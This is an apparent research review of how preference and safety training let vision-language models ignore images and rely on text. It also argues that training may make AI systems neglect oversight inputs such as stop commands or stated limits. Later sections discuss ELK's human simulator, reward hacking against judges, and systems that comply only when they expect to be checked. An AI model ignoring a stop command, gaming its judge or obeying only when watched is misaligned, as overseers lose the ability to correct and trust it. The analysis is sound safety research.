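Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers contain false claims about images. They conclude that DPO can learn preferences from the text and overlook the image.

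The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because in the geometry experiments with gray canvases, training without images also improved skills that needed images at test. Later evidence from reward models makes the explanation more plausible. The 10,000 pairs came from the collection now called VLFeedback, and Li and colleagues' text-only model predicted 85.4% of the preferences in that collection.

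mDPO adds a comparison in which only the image changes:

L_image = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = r(answer, original image) − r(answer, cropped image)

The question and answer are identical in both terms, so the model can't lower this loss using the text alone. Another term stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely during training.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (out of 6) | Answers with hallucinations |
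|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 2.11 | 58% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

Ordinary DPO made LLaVA hallucinate more, while mDPO reduced hallucinations in both LLaVA and Bunny. Part of Bunny's improvement may come from describing fewer objects, since on another test its descriptions covered 67.4% of the relevant objects after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO. A model might also lower mDPO's new loss by learning to recognize cropped images, without connecting the answer to what the image shows.

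Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may overlook parts of other inputs in the same way. The corresponding comparison for a stated limit would use the same response with and without the limit, but they did not test this.

### Safety tests whose text reveals the danger

If the text of a safety test reveals the danger, a model can pass without checking the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, had a safety classifier assess the examples in four existing tests, first with the image and then from the text alone. In every test, the classifier identified nearly all the same harmful examples from the text alone, with a difference of less than one percentage point of the dataset.

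Hu and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question sounds harmless. In one pair, the image shows drugs and syringes, and the question is about getting fast results with "this equipment". A response counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a suitable warning. GPT-4o gave a safe response to 21.4% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%, but both models date from 2024.

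The researchers also compared safety training on text alone with training on images and text. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on SafeBench, one of the four older tests, and on VLSBench.

| Model | Safety training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Images and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
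| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Images and text | 100.0% | 78.4% |

On SafeBench, text-only training looks almost as good as training with images. The difference is larger on VLSBench, where LLaVA remained unsafe in most cases after either kind of training. A developer who relied on SafeBench could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to check images for danger.

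Qwen2-VL's improvement after text-only training is harder to interpret because the model may have applied what it learned from text to dangers in images, or it may have become more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish these explanations because it contains no harmless image-text pairs on which an overcautious model would lose points. Before this training, removing the image in one subset raised Qwen2-VL's safety rate from 16.0% to 29.5%, mostly through refusals. The remaining questions were harmless, so these refusals don't show that the model recognized any danger.

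### The argument about oversight

These results point to a broader concern. Ordinary training might produce capable systems that perform well but neglect the inputs people use to control them. The argument depends on four premises:

- In training, the oversight input seldom changes which output earns the reward.
- The system can use a correlated cue more easily than the oversight input.
- Training scores outcomes, whatever information the system used to reach them.
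- In deployment, the correlation between the cue and the correct output breaks.

If all four conditions hold, a system could earn nearly all the available reward while ignoring the oversight input, and this might go unnoticed until deployment. Even then, this outcome isn't certain, because a system that uses the oversight input would also fit the training data.

There is good evidence that judges often gain little in training from the input that oversight needs. Removing the images hardly lowered the reward models' accuracy on familiar data. The same can be true of models that learn from verifiable rewards, since Ye and colleagues found that some vision-language models could answer many questions from a reinforcement learning dataset without the images.

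Directions vary more in how much they affect the rewarded output. A language model that ignored what users asked would fail on most instruction-following examples, so ordinary requests affect it a lot, but a command to stop might not. Suppose the command appears in one training episode in 1,000, and in nine out of ten of those episodes an error message would make the system stop anyway. The command then determines the right action in one episode in 10,000, so if every episode carries the same reward, ignoring it reduces the total reward by at most 0.01%. But rarity doesn't necessarily weaken the signal in the episodes where the command matters. If the system obeys in some attempts and not in others, a method such as GRPO still gives a clear advantage to the attempts in which it obeys. Developers can also include such episodes more often.

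The oversight input is probably harder to use when it is an image and the competing cue is text. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they let reward models divide each image into more pieces, which makes fine detail easier to extract. Accuracy on unfamiliar data generally improved, but only slightly, and going from 6 to 12 pieces hardly reduced reliance on text. A written command is much easier for a language model to read. But in robots, the object's name was present in the policies' activations and had little effect on the movement, so an input can be hard to connect to the right action even when it is easy to read.

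Training often, but not always, scores only outcomes. In reinforcement learning without a reward for using the right modality, Ma and Lin found that the image's effect on answers grew about twice as much as the sound's. Rewards for intermediate steps can help, but they often come from another judge that may neglect the same evidence. Ma and Lin's judge-scored rewards did not remove the shortcut either.

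Whether deployment breaks the correlation depends on the use. For corrections, a break is almost inevitable, because people most need a stop command when everything else suggests that the system should continue. Training against a judge can also break the correlation, since the system is rewarded for finding whatever the judge scores highly. Khanbayov and Kurban cite *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-based reward models in which trained models earned almost perfect rewards while their true accuracy was low. However, most of the direct evidence on multimodal systems comes from tests that researchers designed to break a correlation, so it doesn't show how often correlations break in ordinary use.

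### The human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related theoretical problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. The system may contain information that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the system's information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

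People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the system knows, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two differ when the images mislead people into thinking the diamond is safe, because the human simulator then reports that it is safe.

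In the terms used earlier, let Y be the answer that people give, X₁ the evidence they can see and X₂ everything else the system knows. If their answers depend only on what they see, then:

I(Y; X₂ | X₁) = 0

The system needs its extra knowledge to tell the truth, but not to predict people's answers. This resembles the most extreme form of the first premise.

The usual remedy is also harder to apply. When a reward model ignores a photograph, people can inspect it and label examples in which the fluent answer is wrong. They can't do this for deceptions they don't notice, and if they label such a case anyway, their mistaken answer favors the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider penalizing complicated or slow reporters, but describe cases in which training could still produce the human simulator. They analyze what could happen in the worst case and don't measure what current systems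 do.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that more capable models can use difficult inputs more easily, so the shortcut loses its advantage. Some evidence supports this. In the test by Cai and colleagues, a plain justification lowered rejection of wrong answers by 39.6 points for Qwen3-VL-2B, 22.9 for the 8B version and 17.8 for the 32B version. The pattern was less regular for Gemma 3, whose 12B version was affected more than both the smaller and larger ones. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge, had a high grounding score, which also fits the reply, but it differs from the other judges in much more than capability.

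In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues trained reward models with two, four and eight billion parameters. Larger models did better overall, but all three did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. Shortcut-aware training improved average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively, so its benefit did not shrink with model size. All three models are far smaller than frontier systems.

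Pretraining could also help by supplying visual features that a model trained from scratch would have to learn. But the reward models, the DPO models and nearly all the judges started from pretrained vision-language models, so pretraining doesn't remove the problem, though it may reduce it. Testing this would require comparing models with different pretraining but the same later training, which none of these experiments did.

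Broad data are a more promising answer if they are varied, not just large. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The model trained on POVID's 16,000 instructions averaged only 53.9% on unfamiliar data. VLFeedback contains answers from many models, which probably makes any one text cue less reliable. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. On the description-length account, a larger dataset helps only if it has enough examples where the harder input improves the prediction.

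Perhaps the best reason to doubt that training leads models to ignore directions is that instruction training makes directions predictive of the correct action. If the same situation appears with many different requests, a model can't work out what to do from the situation alone. The robot results support this, since policies followed their instructions when several tasks shared one scene. But they often failed on new combinations of familiar scenes and requests. Language models are trained on far more varied instructions than these robots were, which should help them follow ordinary requests. It is less clear that this variety helps them follow a limit that almost never conflicts with the rest of the task.

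No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether ordinary training makes a frontier system neglect a stop command or a stated limit. Tests of commercial judge models show how they behave after training, but outsiders can't retrain them with different data to find out why.

### Neglect and deliberate disregard

A system might fail to obey a command through neglect or deliberate disregard. In neglect, the command has little effect because training never connected it strongly to the action. This can happen even if the system has no goal that conflicts with what people want. In deliberate disregard, the system understands what the command requires and acts against it in pursuit of something else.

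Finding the command in a model's activations can't show whether the model deliberately disregarded it or neglected it. A model must represent a command to disregard it deliberately, but it can also represent a command it neglects, as the robot policies did with object names.

Changing the circumstances is a more informative way to distinguish neglect from disregard. Neglect should depend on how familiar the situation is and how strong the competing cue is, and it should affect trivial instructions as well as important ones. Disregard should depend more on what the system would lose by complying, and perhaps on whether it expects anyone to check. The robot failures look like neglect, because the policies lost nothing they had been trained to value by picking up a different object, and they followed new instructions more often when the familiar object was removed.

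Some cases fall in between. Many of the judges could answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation. The image affected their verdicts, but the text affected them too much. Researchers disagree about the cause of such errors. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast two papers. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models could miss an edit even with the two images side by side. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) attributes errors to how models resolve conflicts between image and text. Even a learned tendency to favor text would not be deliberate disregard of the image.

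The choice of remedy depends on whether a system neglects a command or deliberately disregards it. Training on examples in which the command changes the right action should reduce neglect, because it makes the command useful for earning the reward. It might not remove deliberate disregard, since a system could learn to comply only when it expects to be checked.

An agent that exceeds a stated limit may have neglected it, misunderstood it, or understood it and continued anyway, and investigators can't tell which from the violation alone. None of these studies attributes any agent incident in 2026 to learned neglect of an input.
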